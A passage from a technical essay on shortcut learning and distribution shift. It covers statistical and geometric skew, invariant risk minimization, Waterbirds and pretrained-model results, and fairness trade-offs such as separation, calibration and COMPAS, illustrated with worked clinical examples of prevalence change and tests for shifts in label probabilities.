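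0.9 · e^−(a + b) + 0.1 · e^−(a − b)

If both weights start at zero and change continuously, the solution after training time t is

a + b = ln(1 + 1.8t)

a − b = ln(1 + 0.2t)

| Training time t | Stable weight a | Shortcut weight b | b / a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

At first, the shortcut weight b grows 0.8 times as fast as the stable weight a, because the shortcut is right in 90% of cases and wrong in 10%. As the margins grow, the loss flattens and the updates shrink. The shortcut weight never decreases, but it becomes less important as the stable weight outgrows it. This is slow: training a thousand times longer only halves the ratio of b to a. If the shortcut had matched the label half the time, b would have stayed at zero throughout.

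Nagarajan and colleagues call this *statistical skew*, and prove that the relative influence of the shortcut generally declines only like 1/ln t, and more slowly when the association in the source is stronger. To isolate the effect in neural networks, they made two copies of a set of images, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. They then duplicated the first copy until it was ten times as large as the second. The duplicates added no new images, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut.

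In the two-feature example, the model still classifies all four combinations correctly because a is larger than b. It would fail in a target with a stronger shortcut. At t = 100, a misleading shortcut of size 4 instead of 1 contributes −4.31 to the margin, outweighing the stable feature's 4.12. Such a target lacks overlap with the source. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple linear problems like this one, a model trained the ordinary way still works in the target even if it relies somewhat on the shortcut, provided that every combination of features in the target could already occur in the source.

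### When the exceptions are too easy

The other mechanism, *geometric skew*, would remain even if training ran forever. When some set of weights classifies every training case correctly, gradient descent on the usual losses gradually approaches the *max-margin* solution. Of all the sets of weights that give every case a margin of at least 1, this one has the smallest sum of squares. For the four combinations above, it is a = 1 and b = 0, so the shortcut eventually drops out.

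Now suppose that some birds are partly hidden, so that their stable feature has size 0.2 instead of 1. Its sign is still always right. Hidden birds on unusual backgrounds are rare, and the training sample happens to contain none. The weights then have to satisfy

0.2a + b ≥ 1 (hidden birds on their usual background)

a − b ≥ 1 (clearly visible birds on an unusual background)

Using the stable feature alone requires a = 5, with a squared size of 25. The max-margin solution, a = 5/3 and b = 2/3, has a squared size of only 3.2 and classifies every training image correctly. But a hidden bird on an unusual background has a margin of 0.2 · 5/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the model misclassifies it. A single such bird in the training sample would have forced the model to use a = 5 and b = 0.

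In real data, the exceptions are easier to fit mainly because there are fewer of them. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the more images of handwritten digits a max-margin classifier has to separate, the larger its weights become. Let r be the size of the stable weights needed to separate the exceptions, divided by the size needed for the whole data set. For a shortcut with values +1 and −1, they prove that

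1 − 2√r ≤ b ≤ 1/r − 1

If the exceptions are as demanding as the whole data set, r is 1 and the shortcut gets no weight. As the exceptions become few and easy, r approaches 0 and b is at least about 1, so reversing the shortcut lowers a margin by about 2, enough to turn a margin of 1 negative. The bounds are informative mainly when r is near 0 or 1. In the example, r is 1/5, and they allow any b between 0.11 and 4.

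The same reasoning applies when the shortcut has no association with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues took a set of cat and dog images and tinted most of them blue and a few green, regardless of the animal. When they tinted all the test images green, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points.

### Memorised exceptions

A network can also fit the exceptions without learning anything from them. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a linear model 300 inputs: a perfect stable feature of size 1, a shortcut of size 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. They trained it on 1,000 cases with cross-entropy, the usual logarithmic loss. The model classified every training case correctly, but it did worse than chance, with under 40% accuracy, in a target where the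 shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

Because the shortcut is ten times as large as the stable feature, it needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same margin. It gives the right label for about 900 training cases. The other 100 or so are exceptions that contradict the shortcut, but the model can recognise each of them by its particular noise. Suppose the weights on the noise inputs are proportional to the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Each exception's margin then rises in proportion to the number of noise inputs, while the disturbance to any other case grows only with the square root of that number. With enough noise inputs, the model can therefore fit the exceptions without misclassifying the other cases. New exceptions have different noise, so memorising the old ones doesn't help, and the model classified only about 30% of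 the new ones correctly.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature when the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, and there are enough noise inputs per exception. This model had 300 weights and 1,000 training cases, so the common explanation of shortcut learning, that networks have more parameters than training cases, is at best incomplete. They also point out that the geometric account shows that the shortcut gets some weight but does not separate reliance on the stable feature from reliance on noise. A model can give the shortcut some weight and still classify every test case correctly.

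A model that uses only a perfect stable feature can give every case the same margin, whereas a model that relies on the shortcut produces larger margins where the shortcut is right. In the linear example, with fewer inputs than cases, only the stable feature can make all the margins equal. Puli and colleagues therefore tried losses that discourage large margins. On Waterbirds, the best of these raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5%. Without background labels even for choosing the training settings, accuracy on the worst group rose from 69.1% to 78.7%. These gains support their explanation, but last-layer retraining with knowledge of the backgrounds reaches 92%, so large margins are probably only part of the problem.

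### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction searches for stable sets among recorded variables, but a single pixel or word is rarely a stable cause. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is instead meant to learn a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

An exact search is too hard, so researchers usually minimise an approximation:

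Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (dRₑ(w · f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Rₑ is the risk in environment e, f is the model's score, and w is a dummy multiplier. If multiplying all the scores by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the risk in some environment, the model is underconfident or overconfident there, and the second term penalises it with a strength set by λ. If a word agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, no single degree of confidence in that word is right for both, so the penalty discourages the model from using it.

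This works less well when the stable feature is fully informative. In the two-feature example, every model with a > |b| makes no errors in any environment, so if the risk is the error rate, all of these models satisfy IRM's requirement, including those that give weight to the shortcut. Ahuja and colleagues show that adding environments does not help. They propose choosing, among the models that satisfy the requirement, one whose output varies least, because responding to the shortcut makes the output more variable. In a classification test with three environments and a fully informative feature, the error rate was 42% for ordinary training, 45% for IRM and 0% for ordinary training with a penalty on variable output.

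Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on text with three kinds of shortcut. In the first, the label determined which neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", they inserted throughout a review. In the second, a hidden confounder influenced both the recorded label and the inserted word. In the third, they selected texts so that a property such as length correlated with the label. Each shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and misleading in the target. They used ordinary training and IRM to fit only a final linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. The table gives target accuracy for ordinary training, then for IRM.

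| Origin of the shortcut | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topics of news articles | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| A hidden confounder | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine comparisons, but it was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate in the source, where the shortcuts were useful. The first row favours IRM because Grunenwald and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels before inserting the words, so the words carried information about the recorded labels that the text lacked. Flipping labels made a large difference in a separate search over values of λ. On news topics with about 20% of the labels flipped, ordinary training was right for 41% of target articles and IRM for 80%. With clean labels, where an article's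 text nearly determines its topic, ordinary training was right for 81% and IRM for 73%. These results fit Ahuja and colleagues' distinction, although IRM kept an advantage with clean labels when the shortcut came from selection.

The result for confounding is less certain. In the same search, ordinary training beat every version of IRM in all twelve comparisons that involved a confounder, contrary to the accompanying text. The experiment also kept the confounder's distribution fixed and changed only how reliably the inserted word indicated it, so it did not test latent shift.

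They also tried a shortcut that occurs naturally, the association between gender and profession in short biographies. For ten pairs of professions, they reversed the association in the target. Average accuracy was 43% for ordinary training and 79% for IRM. Ordinary training did worst on professions with similar biographies, falling to 8% for attorneys and paralegals, against 77% for rappers and paralegals. The harder the professions were to tell apart, the more the model relied on gender. (Here, too, a quarter of the training labels were wrong by design.)

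### Do larger pretrained models solve the problem?

The latest Waterbirds results give little support to the hope that a model pretrained on billions of images or sentences already recognises birds so well that it doesn't need the background. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that learned from images paired with text. They left the pretrained part unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its output, first with the usual 95% agreement between bird and background and then with 100%.

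| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 91.3% | – | 92.2% | – |
| Zaazou and Thomas's method | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

The classifiers in the top row do no better than the networks of a few years ago. When bird type and background agree in 100% of the labelled images, nothing in those images shows whether "waterbird" refers to the bird or to the water, so a method must get this information elsewhere. Zaazou and Thomas supply it by cutting birds out of photographs, pasting each one onto many random backgrounds, and training the network to give all versions of a bird the same representation. Training on the same composites with ordinary labels reached only 71.4% with CLIP, so the extra images account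 for only part of the gain. Their method also raised worst-group accuracy by more than ten points on natural photographs of animals in unusual settings. Waterbirds is now close to solved for developers who know that the background is the shortcut, but ordinary training still fails on it.

Model size matters less than might be expected. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) compared 194 models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models chose the description that best matched each image. They had no training on the test tasks, so any shortcut came from pretraining. One task was recognising blond hair, which is associated with gender. Another was classifying cars as urban or rural, where the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, were both possible shortcuts. The table gives rank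 correlations, which are 1 if two quantities always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Ordinary accuracy on ImageNet | Worst group, hair colour | Worst group, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

When Sarridis and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in size, the larger model was better on ImageNet, a general image-recognition test, in 25 of 26 pairs. On the cars, the larger model was better in only about half the pairs, and larger models were 4.2 points worse on average. Careful selection of training data seems to help more. Models trained on a filtered set of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group of cars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering. The averages can't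 establish that, because they cover different models, but the comparisons of otherwise matched models also favor filtering.

Language models also rely on some shortcuts but not others. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for superficial cues in a data set for judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The word "never", for example, is much more common in contradictions. They then removed the cues without changing the meaning and checked whether the models' predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues tested, while RoBERTa, which has a similar design but learned from more text, relied on six. An association in the data therefore doesn't prove that a particular model uses it, and better pretraining can remove some shortcuts without removing them all.

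The clearest evidence that a model can have the right information and still follow a shortcut comes from models that combine video, sound and text. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tests sentiment recognition on clips where the words conflict with the other signals. The systems, each built on one of five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, followed the text on 53% to 65% of these clips, yet classified 63% to 73% of the same clips correctly when the text was removed. Their accuracy on the conflicting clips did not improve consistently with size. In another test, on 620 clips, a model with 7 billion parameters got 28.7% right, and a model from the same family with 3 billion got 25.8%. All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the largest systems may behave differently.

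## Keeping error rates or decisions when label probabilities change

In the coloured digits with corrupted labels, P(Y | X) differs between populations, but a predictor that uses only the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in all of them. In the source, this is 15 percentage points less accurate than following the colour, which is right 90% of the time. In a target where the colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the shape-only predictor is 65 points more accurate.

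### Predictions independent of U given the label

The shape-only predictor is stable because, among digits with the same label, its output is unrelated to the colour. If f(X) is the prediction, this means

f(X) ⫫ U | Y

Fairness researchers call this *separation*, or equalised odds if the prediction is yes or no. For them, U is usually a characteristic such as sex or race. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, prove that a predictor with this property has the same risk in every population where P(Y) and P(X | Y, U) match the source, even if the association between U and Y differs.

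For the proof, let s be a value of the prediction. In the target,

q(s, y) = q(y) · Σᵤ q(s | y, u) · q(u | y)

Because the predictor and P(X | Y, U) are both fixed, q(s | y, u) = p(s | y, u). By separation, this equals p(s | y), which comes out of the sum. The remaining terms q(u | y) add up to one, and q(y) = p(y) by assumption, so

q(s, y) = p(y) · p(s | y) = p(s, y)

Each combination of prediction and label therefore occurs exactly as often as before, so any loss calculated from them has the same average. This holds even if the association between U and Y disappears or reverses.

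P(Y | f(X)) doesn't change either. If the shape-only predictor gives a label a 75% chance, about 75% of digits with that shape have that label in every population. But this doesn't hold for each colour separately. In the source, the chance is 96% when the colour agrees with the shape and 25% when it doesn't, and these figures change between populations.

Yi and colleagues note that the proof works without full separation, as long as the average loss within each class is the same for every value of U. When it isn't, they take the largest difference in average loss between values of U within each class, then average these differences over the classes, weighted by P(Y). Suppose 30% of patients are ill, and a test has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for younger patients, and 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for older ones. The weighted average is 0.3 · 10% + 0.7 · 10% = 10 percentage points.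 As long as P(Y) and P(X | Y, U) are fixed, the error rate can't differ by more than this between any two populations. In this example, it can range from 10% to 20%.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove a converse. If π is the share of older patients among the ill, the test's overall sensitivity is

sensitivity(young) + π · [sensitivity(old) − sensitivity(young)]

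Overall sensitivity is the same for every π only if the two groups have equal sensitivity. A hospital that measures the sensitivity gap between the groups to check fairness therefore also measures how far overall sensitivity could move if the mix of the two groups among ill patients changed.

### The unconfounded distribution

In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) show how to train a predictor whose risk is stable in this sense, which they call *risk invariance*. They assume that Y and U both affect the input X but not each other, though Y and U may be associated, perhaps through a shared cause. They also assume that the label affects the input only through a part of it, X*, which can be recovered from X. In a photograph of a bird, X* is the bird and U is the background. The developer needs a record of U for the training cases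 but not for later ones.

Their method targets a hypothetical population, the *unconfounded distribution*, in which U and Y are independent but P(Y), P(U) and P(X | Y, U) are the same as in the source. In this population, the background carries no information about the species, so the best predictor uses only the bird. Since the bird's appearance depends on the species and not the background, this predictor has the same risk in every population where only the association between bird and background differs.

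To imitate the unconfounded distribution, Makar and colleagues weight each training case by

P(y) · P(u) / P(y, u)

If the background matches the bird in 90% of images, and both kinds of bird and background are equally common, each matching image gets a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 and each mismatched image gets 0.25/0.05 = 5. These weights would be enough with unlimited data, but with limited data a few heavily weighted images make the result erratic. Makar and colleagues therefore add a penalty on any difference between the network's representations of images with different backgrounds. They calculate this penalty on the weighted data too. Without the weights, it would push the network to discard real information about the birds, because images with water backgrounds mostly contain waterbirds.

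On the paper's own version of Waterbirds, the combination did better than the other methods, especially on targets far from the source. The penalty helped even when bird and background were unrelated in training, because it made the network less likely to fit accidental details of the background.

They also trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. They removed many of the healthy women from the training data, so that 90% of the remaining women had pneumonia, compared with 10% of the men. In the shifted test set, sex and pneumonia were unrelated. The table gives the area under the curve.

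| Training method | Same association as in training | No association |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty within each class | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Using the weights and penalty together gave the best score after the shift, but that score still fell by 0.10, when in theory it shouldn't have fallen at all. Judging by the printed settings, the share of patients with pneumonia also rose, from 30% to 50%. That can't explain the drop, because the area under the curve doesn't depend on the proportions of ill and healthy patients. The network must still have responded to sex, or to something associated with it. Applying the penalty within each class, which enforces separation directly, gave the steadiest score, but a lower one. Makar and colleagues suspect that small batches of training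 images are not enough to estimate that penalty well.

If U causes the label, the method loses its guarantee, as Blaas and colleagues' first simulation showed.

### The direction of causation decides which independence to require

Developers often test a text model by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the prediction changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) turns this test into a definition. Let X(u) be the input that would have occurred if U had been u and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* if f(X(u)) = f(X(u′)) for all values u and u′.

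No data set contains both versions of the same naturally written review, so a developer can't check this definition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore work out what it implies for available data. A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that U doesn't affect, and the causal graph shows how that part relates to U.

Suppose the task is to predict a film's star rating from a written review, with genre as U. The reviewer's opinion causes the text, so the label causes the inputs. Any path from the genre to the unaffected part of the text passes through the rating, and fixing the rating blocks it. The predictions must therefore satisfy separation.

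Suppose the task is to predict the number of readers who will vote a product review helpful (Y), with the review's sentiment as U. The text causes the label. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also vote more generously, so the kind of product is a common cause of sentiment and votes. The number of votes is a collider between the text and the kind of product. Conditioning on it would create an association between sentiment and the part of the text that sentiment doesn't affect, so the predictions must be independent of U *without* conditioning on Y.

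*Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) extends this analysis to cases where several variables change at once. The table combines its results with those of Veitch and colleagues.

| What causes what | How U and Y are related | Stable predictions are |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the inputs | Common cause or selection | Independent of U given Y |
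| The inputs cause the label | Common cause | Independent of U |
| The inputs cause the label | Selection | Independent of U given Y |
| The inputs cause the label | The label affects U | Independent of U given Y |
| The inputs cause the label | Unrelated | Both |

(The selection case in the third row also requires that the rest of the input add nothing about Y once U and the unaffected part are known.)

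No entry appears in every row, and Kaur and colleagues prove that this remains true after conditioning on other recorded variables. Any method that always enforces the same independence can't find a risk-invariant predictor on at least one kind of data, even if only one variable changes.

The second row is consistent with the proof that separation keeps risk stable, because the proof assumes that P(X | Y, U) stays fixed. A common cause of U and Y can break this assumption when the inputs cause the label. For example, among reviews with the same sentiment and number of votes, the typical text depends on what share are about books. If that share changes, so does P(X | Y, U).

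Experiments bear out the importance of choosing the right constraint. When Veitch and colleagues swapped positive and negative adjectives in product reviews, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the data where the label caused the text, the other penalty made them *more* sensitive. Kaur and colleagues used photographs of toys in which the lighting was associated with the kind of toy. Ordinary training was right for 65.5% of the target photographs, and different constraints gave these results:

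| Representation made independent of lighting | Accuracy in the target |
|---|---|
| Without conditioning | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each class | 79.7% |
| Within each class and environment | 85.4% |

The last constraint is the correct one, because the environments also contained different toys. Even the wrong constraints improved on ordinary training here, but only when enforced at a suitable strength. When Kaur and colleagues enforced one of them too strongly, accuracy fell below 40%.

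Data alone can't generally show whether U and Y are associated because they share a common cause, because of selection, or because Y affects U. The developer has to know which explanation applies, though this is easier than drawing a complete causal graph.

### When the prevalence moves

The guarantees of constant risk so far all assume that P(Y) is fixed, which is often the least realistic assumption for a hospital. A weaker guarantee holds even when P(Y) changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that if the disease becomes more common in some groups but P(X | Y, U) stays the same, any fixed rule keeps its sensitivity and specificity within each group. If the rule also satisfies separation, these rates are the same in all groups, so the overall sensitivity and specificity don't change.

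What a positive result means for a patient still depends on the prevalence, as under any label shift. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The chance that a positive result is right, called the positive predictive value, is

at 10% prevalence: 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18) = 33%

at 30% prevalence: 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 66%

Accuracy changes little, from 81% to 83%. If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can use Bayes' rule to correct the old probability of disease after a positive result. The odds of disease before the test rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 7, a factor of 3.86. Multiplying the old odds after a positive result, 1 to 2, by the same factor gives 1.93 to 1, or a probability of 66%.

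Making predictions independent of U without conditioning on Y does not solve the problem. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, point out that this independence can disappear when the prevalence changes in one group, whereas separation remains. Independence also limits accuracy. If a yes-or-no predictor flags two groups equally often, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their prevalences. With prevalences of 10% and 40%, that sum is at least 30%.

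Separation can also discard useful information when a class contains different kinds of cases. If ill men tend to have severe disease and ill women mild disease, a representation that looks the same for both must leave out some of the difference in severity, which a doctor might need to know to choose a treatment.

### Why an imperfect predictor can't keep everything

When the prevalence changes, a hospital's predictor can almost never both keep its error rates and still report correct probabilities. This follows from two results from the debate about fairness in criminal justice.

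The debate concerned COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, and that the second made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable. If p is the prevalence, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

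FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · (1 − FNR)

PPV, FNR and the share of positive cases, p, together determine the false positive rate. True positives make up p · (1 − FNR) of all cases, and PPV determines how many false positives there are for each true positive. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and FNR, the false positive rate would have to be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

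The same equation applies to two clinics instead of two groups. When the prevalence rose from 10% to 30%, the positive predictive value doubled because the error rates stayed fixed. For a positive result to still mean a 33% chance of disease, with sensitivity still at 90%, the false positive rate would have to rise from 20% to 77%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. A score is *calibrated* if, among people who receive a score of 30%, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. Suppose a score is calibrated at two clinics, and that ill patients have the same average score, a, at both clinics, as do healthy patients, b. At a clinic with prevalence π, calibration makes the average score of all patients equal to π, so

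π · a + (1 − π) · b = π, and therefore b = [π / (1 − π)] · (1 − a)

If the clinics have different prevalences, this can hold at both only when a = 1 and b = 0, which means the predictor is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a predictor can approximately satisfy the requirements only if the prevalences are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

Their model assumes that people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group, which is the independence condition with the group as U. The conflict therefore arises even when the condition holds. In Table A, the condition holds and the probabilities remain correct, yet the average predicted chance of illness among ill patients rises from 69% to 74%.

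Parikh and colleagues' experiments show the trade-off. On Adult, a standard census dataset on income, enforcing separation reduced the gap in error rates between groups from 0.28 to 0.08. But the average prediction missed the actual rate by different amounts in different groups, and that difference grew from 0.02 to 0.15.

### Which quantity to expect to carry over

The causal direction of a prediction task can indicate whether a model will keep its calibration or its error rates. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, distinguishes prognosis, which usually predicts an effect from its causes, from diagnosis, which usually infers a cause from its effects. If only the distribution of the causes changes, a perfectly calibrated prognostic model stays calibrated but its sensitivity and specificity change, while a diagnostic model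 keeps its sensitivity and specificity but loses calibration. If a confounder drives the change, neither result is guaranteed.

He tested this on a published collection of heart-disease models. As predicted, prognostic models varied more between populations than diagnostic models did in how well they separated patients with and without the outcome. But only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies tested diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak evidence.

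Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, doubt that any of these quantities is naturally stable. They take a yes-or-no marker, such as a BRCA1 mutation, and an outcome, such as breast cancer. In their model, the outcome occurs if a person has the marker or some alternative cause, and also has a further cause that every case requires:

outcome = (marker or alternative cause) and required cause

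The positive predictive value carries over only if the required cause is equally common in both populations. The risk for people without the marker carries over only if the share of people with both other causes is unchanged. Sensitivity carries over only if the frequency of the alternative cause rises in exact proportion to the odds of having the marker, and there is no obvious biological reason to expect that. The condition for specificity is even more complicated.

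In their numerical example, all three causes are more common in the target, and the outcome's prevalence rises from 47% to 62%. The table compares the true risks with those from three ways of adapting the source's figures.

| | Risk with the marker | Risk without the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 75.0% | 37.5% |
| Target, true values | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| Keep the source's risks | 75.0% | 37.5% |
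| Keep sensitivity and specificity | 84.8% | 52.8% |
| Raise the odds of all three causes equally | 82.9% | 51.1% |

The last two methods use the target's prevalence, and both come much closer than keeping the old risks. But no method was always best in simulations with many pairs of populations. Keeping the old risks was exactly right when only the marker's frequency changed, and raising all the odds equally did best when the three causes tended to rise and fall together.

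Adjusting a model to a new prevalence therefore relies on a guess about what changed. Sadatsafavi and colleagues cite evidence that such adjustment made heart-disease models less likely to do harm in new populations. In Table A, the same kind of adjustment would have made correct predictions wrong. A hospital that knows only that its prevalence is higher can't tell which of these cases applies.

### When only the decision matters

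Change one number in Table B, so that 40% of older patients with a normal result are ill, not 70%. Among all patients with a normal result, the chance of illness is then

source: (1/3) · 0.40 + (2/3) · 0.05 = 17%

target: 0.818 · 0.40 + 0.182 · 0.05 = 34%

The model's probability is wrong by half, but a doctor who treats patients as ill when the chance exceeds 50% should make the same decision at both clinics. Accuracy falls from 83% to 79%, and no other rule based on the test result could avoid this drop.

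Unlike in the original Table B, the decision is safe for every age mix. The chance of illness after a normal result is a weighted average of 5% and 40%, so it stays below 50%. After a raised result, it is a weighted average of 60% and 90%, so it stays above 50%. In general, a decision remains best under every latent shift if, at each input, the label probabilities for all groups that can produce that input lie on the same side of the threshold. If one group's probability lies on the other side, the best decision reverses in a target made up entirely of that group.

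The result depends on the threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing an ill patient is r times as bad as treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat when the chance of illness exceeds 1/(1 + r). With r = 4, the threshold is 20%. Once older patients make up more than 60% of the clinic's patients, the doctor should then treat even after a normal result, but the source's rule would leave patients with normal results untreated. People may disagree about r. For predictions of reoffending, Chouldechova cites estimates from 2.6 to more than 15, which correspond to thresholds from 28% to about 6% or lower.

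A stable decision is enough when everybody uses the same threshold and the groups' probabilities lie well away from it, as could be the case in a screening programme with a fixed referral rule. Calibrated probabilities are necessary if a doctor tells patients their risk, if patients weigh the side effects of a treatment differently, or if someone will combine the prediction with the result of another test. A hospital with only 100 places on a programme needs to rank its patients correctly, and latent shift can disrupt the ranking even if no patient's probability crosses a threshold.

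### Re-estimating only the part that changed

Sometimes a developer can recover the new label probabilities without any new labels. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* splits the label probabilities into a fixed function and a quantity that varies between environments:

P(Y = y | X = x) = ρ_y(x, ψ(x))

The developer learns ρ from labelled source data and estimates ψ again from unlabelled target inputs.

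In the modified Table B, suppose the clinics also record whether patients have a cough. Among patients with a normal test result, 70% of the ill and 20% of the healthy have one, whatever their age and in both towns. At the new clinic, 36.8% of patients with a normal result have a cough. If c is the unknown chance of illness among them, then

0.70 · c + 0.20 · (1 − c) = 0.368

which gives c = 33.6%, the correct new value. The clinic needed no diagnoses. Here ψ is the frequency of coughing at each test result, and ρ is the calculation that turns it into a chance of illness.

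The age mix and the way the disease arises can both change freely, because the calculation relies only on how the disease produces coughing. A hidden cause of the disease does no harm unless it also affects coughing. With more than two possible labels, the exact method needs one fewer sign like coughing than there are labels. These signs must respond differently enough to the labels for the equations to have a single solution.

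In a simulation with two labels, the inputs that had made a label more likely in training made it less likely in the target. The method was right about 95% of the time on average, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. The method also did better than competing methods at classifying a lamp's brightness into three levels from measurements in a laboratory light tunnel.

The method can fail because it assumes that the coughing rates stay the same. A developer can check that the 70% and 20% rates are stable across several training populations, but not in the target population, where there are no diagnoses. If a cold were going round the new town and 30% of its healthy patients had a cough, 43.4% of patients with a normal result would be coughing, and the clinic would estimate their chance of illness at 47% when it was actually 34%.

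## Testing the condition and measuring departures from it

The independence condition, like the coughing rates, is hard to check in a population without diagnoses. How much of it a developer can test depends on which variables the data include for each population.

| Data the developer has | What the data can reveal |
|---|---|
| X, Y and U from the source | Whether this U helps predict Y once X is known |
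| X and Y from several populations | Whether P(Y \| X) differs among those populations |
| X and Y from the source, X and the overall prevalence from the target | Some changes in P(Y \| X), but not all |
| X and Y from the source, only X from the target | Nothing about P(Y \| X) in the target |

### When the source records include U

If the original clinic recorded ages, it can compare illness rates between older and younger patients who have the same test result. In Table B, 70% of older patients with a normal result are ill, compared with 5% of younger ones. To check whether chance could explain a gap, a statistician can repeatedly shuffle the ages among patients with the same result and count how often the shuffled records show a gap at least as large as the real one. If the independence condition holds, the shuffled records are as likely as the real ones, so the statistician can limit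 the rate of false alarms to a chosen level.

Small gaps are hard to find this way. Of 1,000 patients at the original clinic, about 300 would be older with a raised result and 100 younger with one. If 82% of these older patients and 80% of these younger patients are ill, the observed gap has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so the test will nearly always miss a true gap of two points. The test also covers only the variable that the clinic recorded, so passing it for age doesn't show whether the condition holds for income.

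### When several populations have labels

A developer who has diagnoses from both clinics can test whether P(Y | X) is the same in both without using U. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) describes two ways to do this.

One way to test the condition is to pool the records from both clinics, treat the clinic as a variable, and test whether Y is independent of the clinic given X. Tests of conditional independence assume that each case's clinic is random, but a study usually fixes the number of cases from each clinic. Lee and colleagues solve this problem by drawing the two sample sizes at random and leaving out a few cases.

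The other is to reweight one population's inputs to match the other's and then compare the joint distributions of X and Y. In both Table A and Table B, the weights are 1.4 for a raised result and 0.73 for a normal one. In Table A, after reweighting, 44.8% of source patients are ill and have a raised result, and 4.4% are ill and have a normal one, the same as at the new clinic. In Table B, after reweighting, 11.7% of source patients are ill and have a normal result, compared with 25.6% at the new clinic. Any ordinary two-sample test can detect such a difference if the estimated weights are accurate.

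The reweighting matters because a test without it can raise an alarm even when P(Y | X) hasn't changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that standard two-sample tests can't compare conditional distributions directly. It proposes testing for label shift first. If there is none, the next step is to test the joint distribution of inputs and labels; otherwise, it is to test the inputs separately within each class. None of these tests isolates P(Y | X), so with enough data each would raise an alarm in Table A, where every label probability is still right.

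### When the target has no labels

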